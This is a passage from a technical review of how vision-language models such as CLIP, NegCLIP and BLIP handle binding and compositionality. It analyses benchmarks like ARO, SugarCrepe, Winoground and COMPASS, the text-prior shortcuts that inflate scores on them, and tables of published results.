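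A batch of *N* images then has 2*N* captions, half of them false. For image *I*ᵢ with true caption *C*ᵢ, the loss is

−log [ exp(*s*(*I*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ)/τ) / ∑ₖ exp(*s*(*I*ᵢ, *C*ₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all 2*N* captions and τ sets the scale of the scores. The loss falls as the true caption's score rises above the others, including its own swapped version. The training also asks the model to pick the right image for each caption, but only for the true captions, because no image matches a swapped one.

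A model trained this way can lower the loss by learning to give swapped captions low scores whatever the image shows, because a swapped caption counts as wrong for every image. Favoring a true caption everywhere gains the model little, since that caption is right for one image and wrong for the others. The training therefore rewards a caption preference as well as a larger interaction term *g*, and so do ARO's one-image items.

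To separate the effect of the swaps from the effect of extra training, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO without them.

| ARO test | CLIP | Plain fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attribution | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, MS-COCO | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 59% | 50% | 91% |

The cost elsewhere was small. NegCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, for instance, was 72%, compared with CLIP's 75%.

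The results for individual relations are less encouraging. NegCLIP scored 50% on both "to the left of" and "to the right of", where the wording of the captions offers few clues to the right answer. It improved from 52% to 86% on "on" and from 54% to 75% on "in front of", but fell from 64% to 43% on "under" and from 56% to 29% on "behind". A preference for captions that name certain things first could produce this pattern. A model that scores captions higher when they begin with the person rather than the tree would get "the man is in front of the tree" right and "the tree is behind the man" wrong. Plain fine-tuning had already lowered the score on "behind" to 34%, so the swapped captions can't be the only cause.

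### Testing on the items that fool a language model

Wu and colleagues devised a way to estimate how much of NegCLIP's improvement came from the captions alone. They set aside the 84.5% of ARO's attribution items that three language models combined could solve from the captions. They tested the vision-language models on the remaining items, where the more plausible caption is false, and called the result hard-test accuracy. The linguistic gap is a model's overall accuracy minus its hard-test accuracy. A model whose choices don't depend on plausibility should have a gap of about zero.

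| Model | Overall | Hard-test accuracy | Linguistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.4% | 57.9% | 3.4 |
| CLIP, plain fine-tuning | 63.2% | 60.4% | 2.7 |
| NegCLIP | 74.9% | 61.7% | 13.2 |
| BLIP, matching head | 88.6% | 88.1% | 0.5 |
| Flava, matching head | 68.8% | 71.1% | −2.3 |

NegCLIP beats plain fine-tuning by almost 12 points overall but by only about one point on the hard items. Its accuracy on the easy items, calculated from these figures, is about 77%, compared with 64% for plain fine-tuning. Nearly all the improvement is therefore on items that a language model can solve without the image.

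BLIP's matching head is just as accurate on the hard items as on the rest, even though it could have used the same shortcut. A text shortcut in a dataset is a reason to doubt a high score, but it doesn't prove that a particular model used the shortcut.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the swapped captions taught NegCLIP only linguistic priors, not how images and text fit together. The attribution results don't quite support this. If training had only added a preference for plausible captions, NegCLIP should have become worse on the hard items, where that preference favors the wrong answer. Its performance on them stayed level, so something else probably offset the preference. NegCLIP may have become slightly better at matching attributes to objects in the image, or it may have learned a clue in the text that the language models missed.

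The relation results fit their conclusion better. Wu and colleagues kept only the relations with at least ten hard items, about a fifth of the total. On the hard items for these relations, CLIP scored 55.9%, CLIP with plain fine-tuning 50.5% and NegCLIP 48.6%. NegCLIP had the highest overall accuracy on the same relations (60.9%), as a stronger preference for plausible captions would produce.

NegCLIP scored 71.6% on the hard items of the MS-COCO word-order test, against 27.1% for plain fine-tuning. But it was trained on rearranged MS-COCO captions, so it may have learned to recognize such captions. Restricting the test to hard items removes only the clues that the chosen language models can use. SugarCrepe's balancing has the same weakness.

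Their NegCLIP is also a replication that leaves out the similar photos. It still scored slightly higher on attribution than the original (74.9% against 71%), so the gains on ARO don't seem to depend on those photos. But the similar photos are the part of the training that a model can't solve by preferring some captions over others, because each photo has its own true caption. The original NegCLIP might therefore have a smaller linguistic gap.

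### The same training, tested on SugarCrepe

Hsieh and colleagues checked whether the gains hold when the false captions are more natural. They fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with three kinds of rule-generated false captions, then tested the models on both rule-generated captions and the more natural ones in SugarCrepe. Each item had two captions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Training | Rule-made swaps | SugarCrepe, replace | SugarCrepe, swap | SugarCrepe, add |
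|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 71.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% | 75.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.8% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| With replacements | 90.0% | 88.3% | 74.9% | 90.2% |
| With swaps | 94.5% | 85.5% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| With negations | 68.9% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 85.8% |
| Original NegCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| People | 100% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Hsieh and colleagues found that adding swapped captions to fine-tuning raised scores by 25.7 points on rule-made swaps but only 5.4 on SugarCrepe's swaps. When they trained smaller models from scratch, swapped captions added 32 points on the rule-made test and 8 on SugarCrepe. They conclude that the models had mostly learned to spot the oddities of rule-made captions.

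Results from the model trained with replacements support this explanation. That model gained 21 points on rule-made swaps without training on any, and it did almost as well on SugarCrepe's swaps as the model trained with swaps. If swap training taught binding in particular, the swap-trained model should have had a larger advantage.

Even the 5.4 points may not come from binding, since BlindCap, the blind model from Udandarao and colleagues, does about as well on SugarCrepe's swaps. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) says that training on MS-COCO may give models an unfair advantage on SugarCrepe, which takes its photos and true captions from MS-COCO. This advantage could explain why plain fine-tuning raised CLIP's swap score by 7.6 points, more than the swapped captions then added.

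### Rewordings that are still true

If every altered caption in training is false, a model can learn that alterations make captions false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by adding hard positives, small rewordings that keep the caption true.

For swaps, they reversed the order of the two phrases in the true captions of ARO's attribution items. "The crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat", while the false caption was still "the open cat and the crouched door". For replacements, they used items from VL-CheckList. "Cutting board next to pan" became "cutting board near pan", while the false caption put the cutting board "far from" the pan. In the stricter test, both true captions must score higher than the false one.

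| Model | Swaps, original test | Swaps, with rewording | Replacements, original test | Replacements, with rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% |
| CLIP | 60.5% | 49.6% | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| NegCLIP | 70.9% | 56.7% | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| DAC-LLM | 72.0% | 61.1% | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| Kamath and colleagues, false captions only | 74.3% | 60.5% | 73.9% | 55.7% |
| Kamath and colleagues, with true rewordings | 73.2% | 61.1% | 69.0% | 58.0% |
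| People | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The drops are hard to interpret by themselves, because a random guesser would lose 16.7 points. We can account for this by rescaling each score so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. On the replacement items, DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP trained with replacements and with longer captions written by a language model, falls from 75% to 23% on this scale. CLIP falls from 23% to 20%, so almost all of DAC-LLM's advantage disappears.

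NegCLIP does better than that, keeping about half its lead over CLIP on swaps (11 points, down from about 21 on the same scale). But the remaining lead isn't necessarily evidence of binding. "The open door and the crouched cat" is a more plausible phrase than "the open cat and the crouched door", so a language prior would favor both the original caption and its true rewording over the swap. Adding true rewordings can therefore detect a model that rejects any altered caption, but not one that rejects implausible captions.

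DAC-LLM's scores suggest that it rejects altered captions even when they are true. On the replacement items, its average score was 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the false ones and 0.131 for the true rewordings. CLIP's corresponding averages were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229. Training lowered DAC-LLM's scores for all three kinds of caption, and lowered them most for the true rewordings.

Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on one false caption and one true rewording for each of 591,753 MS-COCO captions. Compared with training on false captions only, this raised the stricter score by 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps. Tolerance of one kind of rewording didn't carry over to the other. A model trained only on swaps, both false and true, did well on the swap test but scored 51.6% on replacements, while a model trained only on replacements did well on replacements but poorly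 on swaps. This looks more like learning which particular edits are harmless than learning to compare a caption's meaning with the photo.

### Dividing out the caption's probability

For generative models, researchers can estimate the caption's share of a score directly. The correction from Lin and colleagues, which divides *P*(*C* | *I*) by *P*(*C*) raised to a power α, allows for tests whose captions have different frequencies from those in the training data:

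*P*ₜₑₛₜ(*C* | *I*) ∝ *P*(*C* | *I*) × *P*ₜₑₛₜ(*C*) / *P*(*C*)

When a test's true and false captions are equally common, *P*ₜₑₛₜ(*C*) is the same for all of them, so α should be 1. Lin and colleagues estimate *P*(*C*) from a few images of random noise. In logarithms, the corrected score is

log *P*(*C* | *I*) − α log *P*(*C*)

The second term doesn't depend on the image. Subtracting it changes the caption preference but leaves *g* and the image preference alone, so it can help with choosing captions but not images. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on Winoground fit this. With α = 1, the text score rose from 36.3% to 44.3% and the group score from 24.8% to 27.5%, while the image score stayed at 37.0%. BLIP's text score rose from 27.5% to 33.7%.

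On datasets with implausible false captions, the correction removes a clue that was helping the model. With α = 1, BLIP's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 68.1% on ARO's relations, from 95.3% to 87.9% on attribution, from 78.1% to 28.3% on CREPE's swaps, and from 99.5% to 44.5% on ARO's Flickr30k word-order test.

These lower scores are more useful for measuring binding than the higher ones. Without the correction, BLIP scored barely higher on ARO's relations with the photo than with a noise image. The corrected score of 68.1% suggests that the photo does provide some information about who is doing what, which the strong prior had obscured. But noise images give only an estimate of the prior, and if that estimate is too high for common captions, dividing by it unfairly favors rare ones.

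Choosing α to maximize accuracy defeats this purpose. On ARO's relations, the tuned version scores 89.1%, the same as with no correction, because using the shortcut gives the highest accuracy on that test.

### Measuring how much each input contributes

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, measure how much a model uses the image and the text without looking at whether its answers are right. Their method works on any model that gives a score for an image and a caption:

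1. Divide the input into text tokens and image patches, usually 16 patches.
2. Hide random combinations of them, by masking the tokens and blacking out the patches, and record the score each time.
3. Estimate each part's Shapley value φ, which is the average change in the score when that part is added to the others.
4. Add up the sizes of these values, ignoring their signs, for the text (Φ_T) and for the image (Φ_I).

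The text's share is Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I), and the image's share is the rest. On VALSE, the text's share averaged 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for the early fusion model LXMERT, and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF.

These shares did not correlate with accuracy. On two of VALSE's counting tests, LXMERT's accuracy was 69.2% when the false captions used larger numbers and 42.6% when they used smaller ones, which suggests that it was biased toward captions with small numbers. Its text share was about 47% on both. Parcalabescu and Frank present this stability as a strength, because the measure describes how a model uses its inputs even when its answer is wrong.

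Measuring how much the text and the image each contribute to a score can also miss a text shortcut. Suppose a model scores captions mostly by whether their nouns match the objects in the photo, with a small bonus for plausible wording. The text and the image might each contribute half of every score. But "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" have the same nouns, so only the bonus would decide between them. An even split therefore shows that a model uses both inputs, but not that it uses the image to choose between two captions.

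### Newer training methods

Since 2025, researchers have more often tested new training methods on datasets that make some of these shortcuts harder to use. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that methods based on specially written false captions (hard negatives) do substantially worse on SugarCrepe++, which adds a second true caption. Its own method uses no hard negatives and trains CLIP to focus more on individual concepts in ordinary captions. It came within 0.8 points of DAC-LLM's average on SugarCrepe and also did well on SugarCrepe++.

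Datasets with two images per item are a better test. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) introduced one made from computer-generated scenes, in which every false caption is a swap. The group score was 1.4% for CLIP, 1.8% for NegCLIP and 1.2% for FSC-CLIP, another version of CLIP trained to handle such captions. On Delisle and Perona's CompoSET, CLIP scored 4.4% and NegCLIP 7.0%. A large image preference could hide some improvement in *g*, so these scores don't prove that NegCLIP learned nothing about binding. Comparing how often *g* is positive before and after training would be a more direct test.

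Miranda and colleagues had more success when they left CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained a small network to compare image patches with words. This raised the group score to 15.1%, a large improvement but still slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

*BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps CLIP frozen and trains a small scorer on its patches and words, using altered MS-COCO captions, including swapped ones. The scorer compares two captions at once, and reversing their order exactly reverses its answer. A rule that always picks the shorter caption would also reverse its answer, so the reversal doesn't show that any preference must come from the image, as Song and colleagues argue it does.

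BindCLIP's results on What's Up are better evidence, because a pair counts only if the model gets both arrangements of the same objects right. BindCLIP got 17 of 410 pairs right and CLIP got 4. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but guessing at random among the four captions for each photo would get about 26 pairs right. On SugarCrepe's swapped attributes, BindCLIP gained 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.6.

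SCRAMBLe is a generative model made by training Molmo-7B to prefer true captions over hard negatives written by a language model. Bhattacharya lists its Winoground group score as 54.8%. To measure how much the training contributed, one would need to subtract Molmo-7B's score before that training.

Chodavarapu (2026) makes that kind of comparison in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*. Chodavarapu trained three generative models on multiple-choice questions in which each correct answer competes with two similar wrong ones. Some questions ask where one object is relative to another, and others ask about colors, counts or who is wearing what. The last kind was a poor test, because six models answered 66% to 95% of those questions correctly when a gray image replaced the photo.

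The first version of the training also had a bug. About 97% of the positions it scored were placeholders for the image rather than words, and the training made both LLaVA models worse. After fixing the bug, Chodavarapu tested the models on spatial questions from a separate dataset, CV-Bench, and averaged the results over both answer orders.

| Model | Before training | All question types | Spatial questions only | Other types only |
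|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the improvement required training on spatial questions, so learning the answer format can't explain it. For LLaVA-NeXT, about two-thirds of the gain also appeared for relation words that had been only wrong answers in training. A preference for words that had been correct can't explain that part, so LLaVA-NeXT probably got better at telling where objects are relative to each other.

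But the improvement was narrow. When the models had to judge whether a spatial statement about a photo was true, LLaVA-NeXT gained at most about 3 points and the other two gained nothing. After training, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the study's own spatial questions no longer depended on the image.

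## What else can make a model fail a pair?

A model that doesn't detect the mug in a photo may fail the mug and grass item for a reason unrelated to binding. Chodavarapu makes a similar point about generative models, which can report an object that isn't in the image even when they assign attributes to objects correctly.

Two studies have tried to separate binding from other causes of failure. Diwan and colleagues examined what each Winoground item requires, and Gandhi and colleagues built COMPASS to compare long captions with their separate parts.

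### What Winoground items require besides binding

Diwan and colleagues took 29 pages of notes on the 400 items and turned the recurring patterns into six tags. One annotator assigned the tags, the others checked them, and the group discussed any disagreements. 229 items have at least one tag, and the other 171 have none. Some items have several tags, which brings the total to 298 assignments. The table gives CLIP's scores for each group.

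| Tag | Items | Example | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | "shedding its leaves" / "leaves its shedding" | 76.7% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | "the person with the kids is sitting" / "the person is sitting with the kids" | 30.4% | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Visually difficult | 38 | Which of two people has brown eyes and which has blue | 15.8% | 0% | 0% |
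| Unusual image | 56 | Which of two lollipops is sad and which is surprised | 25.0% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Unusual text | 50 | "the brave in the face of fear" / "fear in the face of the brave" | 30.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | Which of two cups someone filled first | 24.4% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| No tag | 171 | "there is a mug in some grass" / "there is some grass in a mug" | 30.4% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
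| Random guessing | | | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

In the non-compositional example, "leaves" is a noun in one caption and a verb in the other, so the captions don't describe the same things in different arrangements. Other items with this tag contain compounds or idioms, such as "banana split" and "fishing for compliments". The ambiguous example is hard because the first caption is true of both photos. In the cup example, a model has to notice steam and infer which cup was filled more recently.

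In the main text of their paper, Diwan and colleagues swap the names of Winoground's text and image scores. They define the image score as picking the right caption for each image, which is Winoground's text score, and the text score as picking the right image for each caption. Their tables and the table above use Winoground's names, so a reader who applied the main text's definitions to the tables would wrongly conclude that CLIP is better at picking images than captions.

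CLIP beats guessing on all three measures only for the non-compositional items, which don't require binding. Thrush and colleagues had also noticed that CLIP's text score was close to that of people on the 26 items that swap both objects and relations, which have some of the shortest and least compositional captions in the dataset.

The zeros on the visually difficult items are too low to come from random guessing, which would pass the image score on nine or ten of the 38. Diwan and colleagues suggest that some of these images may not give the model enough visual information. If CLIP can't see the eye color, it picks the image it prefers for both captions and fails. This preference also lowers its score on the other items, but if it had passed the visually difficult items at the 11.1% rate it managed on the untagged ones, it would have passed about four of the 38.

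Visual difficulty doesn't affect every model this way. UNITER, an early fusion model, had a text score of 31.6% on these items and 31.75% on the whole dataset. LXMERT, another fusion model, had its best text score on them (21.1%), which is still below chance. Both models get their image features from an object detector, which may help them with small objects.

### The 171 untagged items

Small objects, odd wording and the other tagged problems don't explain most of CLIP's failures, because CLIP does about as badly on the items without them. *Long Story Short* (Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) repeated the breakdown by tag and found that CLIP's group score was 9.3% on the untagged items and 9.0% overall. None of the seven related models tested scored above 13.4% on the untagged items, and even NegCLIP scored only 8.7%.

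Larger and newer dual encoders do somewhat better. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025), in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested the giant version of SigLIP 2 on the same 171 items. Its text score was 42.7%, well above chance, but its image score was 19.3% and its group score was 15.2%.

A model's preference for certain images or captions may make it fail some pairs that it has the information to match correctly. *MASS* (2025) introduces a way to reduce language bias in image-text matching and reports that most of its improvement on Winoground came from the untagged items. The paper concludes that the method helps models understand how captions are composed, but a simpler explanation is that the models already had some information about composition and a preference for certain wording outweighed it.

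Current generative models can solve some of the untagged items. Zhu and colleagues report a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, or 279 of the 400 items. Only 229 items have a tag, so GPT-4.1 must have solved at least 50 of the untagged ones.

### Is the problem in the text, the image or the combination?

Diwan and colleagues also ran three experiments to find out where CLIP, UNITER and LXMERT go wrong. The first used an easier task, finding the right image for a caption among all 800 Winoground images, or the right caption for an image among all 800 captions. A model that recognized everything but ignored binding could still rank both members of a pair at the top of its list, so the right one would always be in the top two.

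| Right image for a caption is in the | CLIP | UNITER | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 32.9% | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Top 2 | 54.4% | 31.4% | 10.1% |
| Top 5 | 72.4% | 45.0% | 18.6% |
| Top 10 | 81.3% | 55.3% | 26.5% |

For almost half of the captions, CLIP did not rank the correct image in its top two, so it often failed before binding mattered. Some of these misses may not be real errors, since a caption can also fit an image from another item. But that can't explain the large differences between the models, which all do badly on Winoground's own measures. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data matters. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, UNITER on 4.2 million and LXMERT on only 180,000. LXMERT's failure on the mug and grass may therefore be weak evidence about binding, because the model has trouble finding even roughly the right photo.

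Models also get no training on the Winoground task, and they score one image with one caption at a time, so they can't compare the alternatives. Diwan and colleagues trained their probes on UNITER and LXMERT to test whether this was why models failed. Each probe took two vectors as input, each representing an image together with a caption. They left out CLIP, which doesn't produce such a joint vector.

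The control probes learned from data with half of the answers reversed, so their scores show how well a probe does on new items when there is no consistent rule to learn. Over 11 runs, UNITER's probes for choosing a caption scored 53.5% to 59.5%, and their controls scored 44.0% to 54.8%. For choosing an image, the probes scored 52.2% to 55.0% and the controls 44.2% to 54.5%. LXMERT's probes did no better than its controls.

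Diwan and colleagues conclude that the vectors may not contain the information needed for Winoground, but add that a different probe might find it. The second possibility deserves more emphasis than they give it. Their probes had four layers, with 1,024 units in each hidden layer, so they had millions of parameters and only 300 training items. They could easily have memorized those items instead of learning a general rule. Later probes of other models do find binding information.

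### Rewording the captions

The third experiment tested whether the models fail because the two captions look too similar. Diwan and colleagues used automatic tools to produce up to 22 rewordings of each caption, replacing words with synonyms or slang, translating the caption into German and back, or paraphrasing it. For example, "a human viewing a cat on a screen" became "a person who looks at a cat on a screen". Others were less faithful. One changed the cat to a lion, and another, "what is it like to look at a cat on screen", left out the human.

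For each item, they trained a linear classifier to separate the rewordings of one caption from those of the other. It separated them perfectly 81.3% of the time for LXMERT and 84.7% for UNITER, compared with 10.9% and 19.0% when the rewordings were grouped at random. For CLIP, it did so only 3.5% of the time.

CLIP's result is hard to interpret. An item has at most 46 captions, counting the originals, and each is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. With so few points, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups unless some of the points coincide. The classifier may therefore have failed more because of its settings than because of the content of CLIP's vectors.

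A harder test used one probe for all the items. Given a rewording of one of an item's two captions, the probe had to pick the caption with the same meaning, using only the text vectors. On new items, CLIP's probe beat chance by about 10 percentage points, so its text encoder keeps some of the difference in meaning. For LXMERT, accuracy rose through the early layers and began to fall at layer 9, where the text first interacts with the image. For UNITER, accuracy fell in the last two layers.

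Diwan and colleagues then tried to improve the models' performance on the original task by combining each caption's score with the mean or maximum score of its rewordings. They chose the weighting that gave the highest group score on the same items. Although this should have favored the method, the group score rose only from 9.5% to 9.75% for CLIP, from 7.25% to 8.25% for UNITER and from 2.75% to 3.25% for LXMERT.

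Diwan and colleagues infer that the main problem probably lies in fusing the text with the image rather than in understanding the text. Their evidence that text understanding isn't the main problem is stronger than their evidence that fusion is. The text encoders seem to distinguish the captions to some extent, but the experiments did not test whether the image encoders distinguish the photos, which the slides for their talk list as an open question. If the image vector doesn't record which thing is inside the other, no method of combining it with the text can recover that information. The rewordings also don't remove the image preference, so they could add useful information without changing which photo scores higher.

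### Comparing a caption with its parts

COMPASS tests whether a model can recognize each element of a caption separately. Gandhi and colleagues built captions from the scene graphs of 5,000 Visual Genome photos. The caption "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room ..." has five elements: three objects, one attribute and one relation.

For a caption *C* with *N* elements, they make *N* false captions *C*₁′ to *C*ɴ′, each with a different element replaced. One of them changes the sofa to a chair. They also write a short caption *d*ᵢ for each element, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and make the same replacement in it to get *d*ᵢ′, "There is a chair in the image". The model then faces two tests:

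- Composed(*C*) = 1 if *s*(*I*, *C*) > *s*(*I*, *C*ᵢ′) for every *i*, and 0 otherwise
- Decomposed(*C*) = 1 if *s*(*I*, *d*ᵢ) > *s*(*I*, *d*ᵢ′) for every *i*, and 0 otherwise

The integration gap is the difference between them:

Δ(*C*) = Decomposed(*C*) − Composed(*C*)

The table gives the average gap in percentage points for three kinds of caption. A positive average means the model does better when it is given the parts separately. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, PE-CLIP is a newer dual encoder, CE-CLIP is a version of CLIP trained on false captions, and Qwen3 here is a model that turns images and text into vectors.

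| Model | Objects and attributes | Objects and relations | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| PE-CLIP | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| NegCLIP | −2.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| CE-CLIP | −20.3 | −5.0 | −5.7 |
| BLIP | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 | 11.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

Most of the gaps are positive but small compared with the fall in accuracy as captions get longer. On captions with objects and attributes, OpenCLIP's composed accuracy fell from 55.7% with two elements to 7.5% with 12, while its decomposed accuracy fell from 55.3% to 9.6%. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that combining the elements accounts for only part of the decline.

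But the decomposed accuracy would fall even if a model recognized every part equally well, because captions with more elements have more parts to get right. If OpenCLIP's errors on different parts were independent, its results would imply that it got 74% of the parts right in the two-element captions and 82% in the 12-element ones. So the fall isn't evidence that OpenCLIP gets worse at recognizing individual parts.

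The two tests also have different chance levels. A random guesser passes the composed test with probability 1/(*N* + 1) and the decomposed test with probability 1/2ᴺ. With five elements, these are 16.7% and 3.1%. A random guesser would have a gap of −8 to −14 points, depending on caption length, although it isn't combining anything. This probably makes the drop in accuracy from combining elements look smaller than it is, especially for long captions, where several models score close to chance.

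CE-CLIP's negative gaps have at least two possible explanations. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that its training helps it use the elements of a caption together. It may instead have learned to reject altered captions. COMPASS has only one image per item, so it can't rule this out. Winoground can rule it out, and CE-CLIP does worse than CLIP there. On the untagged items, Salazar and colleagues measured text scores of 20.3% for CE-CLIP and 32.0% for CLIP.

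### Does each extra element make the others harder?

In a second analysis, Gandhi and colleagues tested one type of element at a time. Each true caption competed with four false ones in which only objects, only attributes or only relations had changed. They then used regression to estimate how accuracy on that type changed with the number of objects, attributes and relations in the caption:

accuracy = β_O *n*_O + β_A *n*_A + β_R *n*_R + α

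Here *n*_O, *n*_A and *n*_R are the numbers of each type, each β is the effect of adding one more, and α is a constant. In captions with all three types, each extra object lowered accuracy on objects by 1.8 to 3.6 points, depending on the model. Each extra attribute lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.6 to 4.1 points, and each extra relation lowered accuracy on relations by 1.7 to 7.1. Adding elements of the other types usually changed accuracy less, and often raised it. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP showed the same pattern.

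Gandhi and colleagues suggest that models may have a limited capacity for several elements of the same type. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) gives this some support. It reports that the more objects an image contains, the less similar its vector is to the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity is no higher than for random noise. CLIP might still choose the right label, though, because the scores of wrong labels might fall too.

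The design of the test could also produce much of the pattern. If a caption has one attribute, all four false captions change that attribute, so a model that recognizes that the sofa is dark brown can reject them all. If it has four attributes, each false caption can change a different one, so the model has to recognize all four. Accuracy would then fall with the number of attributes even if they didn't interfere with one another. Adding an object or a relation doesn't change how many attributes the model has to check, which would explain why it lowers accuracy less. A test could separate this explanation from interference by adding elements of one type while keeping the number that the false captions change fixed.

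COMPASS also provides little evidence about binding itself, because each false caption replaces an element with one that isn't in the photo's scene graph. The integration gap measures how much harder it is to notice a wrong element in a longer caption. A model with no gap could still confuse a brown sofa and white wall with a white sofa and brown wall.

### Recognizing the parts but failing the swap

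A binding failure would be clearest in a model that recognizes each part of a scene but can't tell two arrangements of the parts apart. Miranda and colleagues come close to testing this. Their method cuts an image into 270 overlapping crops and a caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog". It finds the crop that best matches each phrase, then averages the similarities. A crop that shows only the cat doesn't contain the dog's color, so the model can match it to "black cat" without having to work out which color belongs to which animal.

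On computer-generated scenes in which two objects swap colors, this raised the group score of SigLIP 2's giant version from 6.0% to 95.7%. For swapped materials, the score rose from 2.3% to 91.7%. In earlier tests on similar scenes, splitting the caption without cropping the image didn't help. The model could evidently recognize the colored objects, so poor recognition can't explain its failure on the whole images. For swapped sizes, the score rose only from 6.8% to 20.2%, probably because a crop of one object doesn't show how large it is compared with the other.

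On Winoground's 171 untagged items, the same method raised the group score only from 15.2% to 18.1%. Many of their captions, like "a snake eats a bird", have two objects, one relation and no attributes. Finding the snake and the bird in separate crops doesn't show which one is eating the other.

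## Do the paired images differ only in binding?

Giving the false caption its own image stops a model that sees only the text from passing, but the two images may then differ in ways the captions don't mention. Two captions can differ only in whether the snake eats the bird or the bird eats the snake, but photos of these scenes will usually also differ in background, lighting and camera angle. One image may be a photograph and the other generated, so a model can tell them apart by style. The images may also show unrelated scenes.

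Neither difference necessarily helps a model. If a model gives beach photos higher scores whatever the caption, this adds to its image preference but doesn't change the interaction term *g*. A difference between the images can raise *g* only if it goes together with some difference between the captions.

### Generated images

In *BiVLC*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) added a second image to each SugarCrepe item. An image generator drew four pictures for each false caption, and annotators picked the best one or rejected all four. In a second round, annotators saw the original caption with both images, and an item stayed in only if they chose the original photo. The two rounds removed 61% of the items and left 2,933. CLIP's group score on these was 49.1%, compared with 86.8% for people.

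Testing with a second image showed that some apparent progress was false. Fine-tuning CLIP on false captions written by a language model raised its SugarCrepe score from 76.6% to 93.4%, but the same model scored 57.5% on BiVLC, below the 61.0% that CLIP reached after plain fine-tuning on MS-COCO.

BiVLC pairs a real photo with a generated image, and Udandarao and colleagues warn that models can easily tell the two apart. Miranda and colleagues tested how much this helps on BiVLC by training one classifier to recognize generated images and another to recognize machine-written captions. The image classifier was always right, while the caption classifier was right only 57% of the time. A system that matched images to captions using only the classifiers' outputs had a group score of 19.6%, and a version with better encoders reached 26.4%. Miranda and colleagues conclude that recognizing generated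 images isn't enough to do well on BiVLC, which seems right.

But the same two systems had text scores of 66.7% and 75.0%. Since the image labels are always right, a system passes the text score whenever it correctly judges which caption sounds more machine-written. A model that scored pairs this way would have a positive *g* in two-thirds to three-quarters of the items, compared with half by chance. The clues in SugarCrepe's captions therefore remain to some extent, because a model can match machine-written captions to machine-made images. GroupMatch, which only checks whether *g* is positive, would be more vulnerable to this shortcut than the group score.

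CLIP also seems to favor the generated images. It picked the right image for 82.8% of the captions for generated images, but only 69.2% of the captions for photos. This is possibly because the generated images were made to fit their captions, whereas a photo usually contains many things its caption leaves out.

*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) avoids the mismatch in style by using generated images for both halves of each pair. Each of its 1,000 items has two captions with the same words but the colors swapped, such as a yellow umbrella and a white dress in one and a white umbrella and a yellow dress in the other. Image generators often mix up the colors too, so annotators chose the images that fit the captions and discarded the item if none did. On the 300 test items, the group score was 11.7% for CLIP, 30.3% for SigLIP and 87.3% for BLIP's matching head.

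To check whether generated images were the problem, Burapacheep and colleagues replaced the color-swapped pair in each item with a random pair from elsewhere in the dataset. CLIP's group score rose to 99.7%, so it can recognize what these images show. But this doesn't show that CLIP can detect the color of each object, because two random items usually contain different objects.

Fine-tuning on 1,400 training pairs raised CLIP's ColorSwap score to 63.0%, but its Winoground score fell from 9.0% to 6.25%, so the improvement on color swaps didn't carry over to other swaps.

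### Images of the same scene

*Equivariant Similarity for Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced EqBen, whose paired images share a background. Some pairs are frames from the same video, some come from a graphics program, and the rest are generated images in which an editing method has changed one detail. CLIP's group score was 79.0% on the edited images but 3.3% on frames from Action Genome, a collection of videos of everyday actions.

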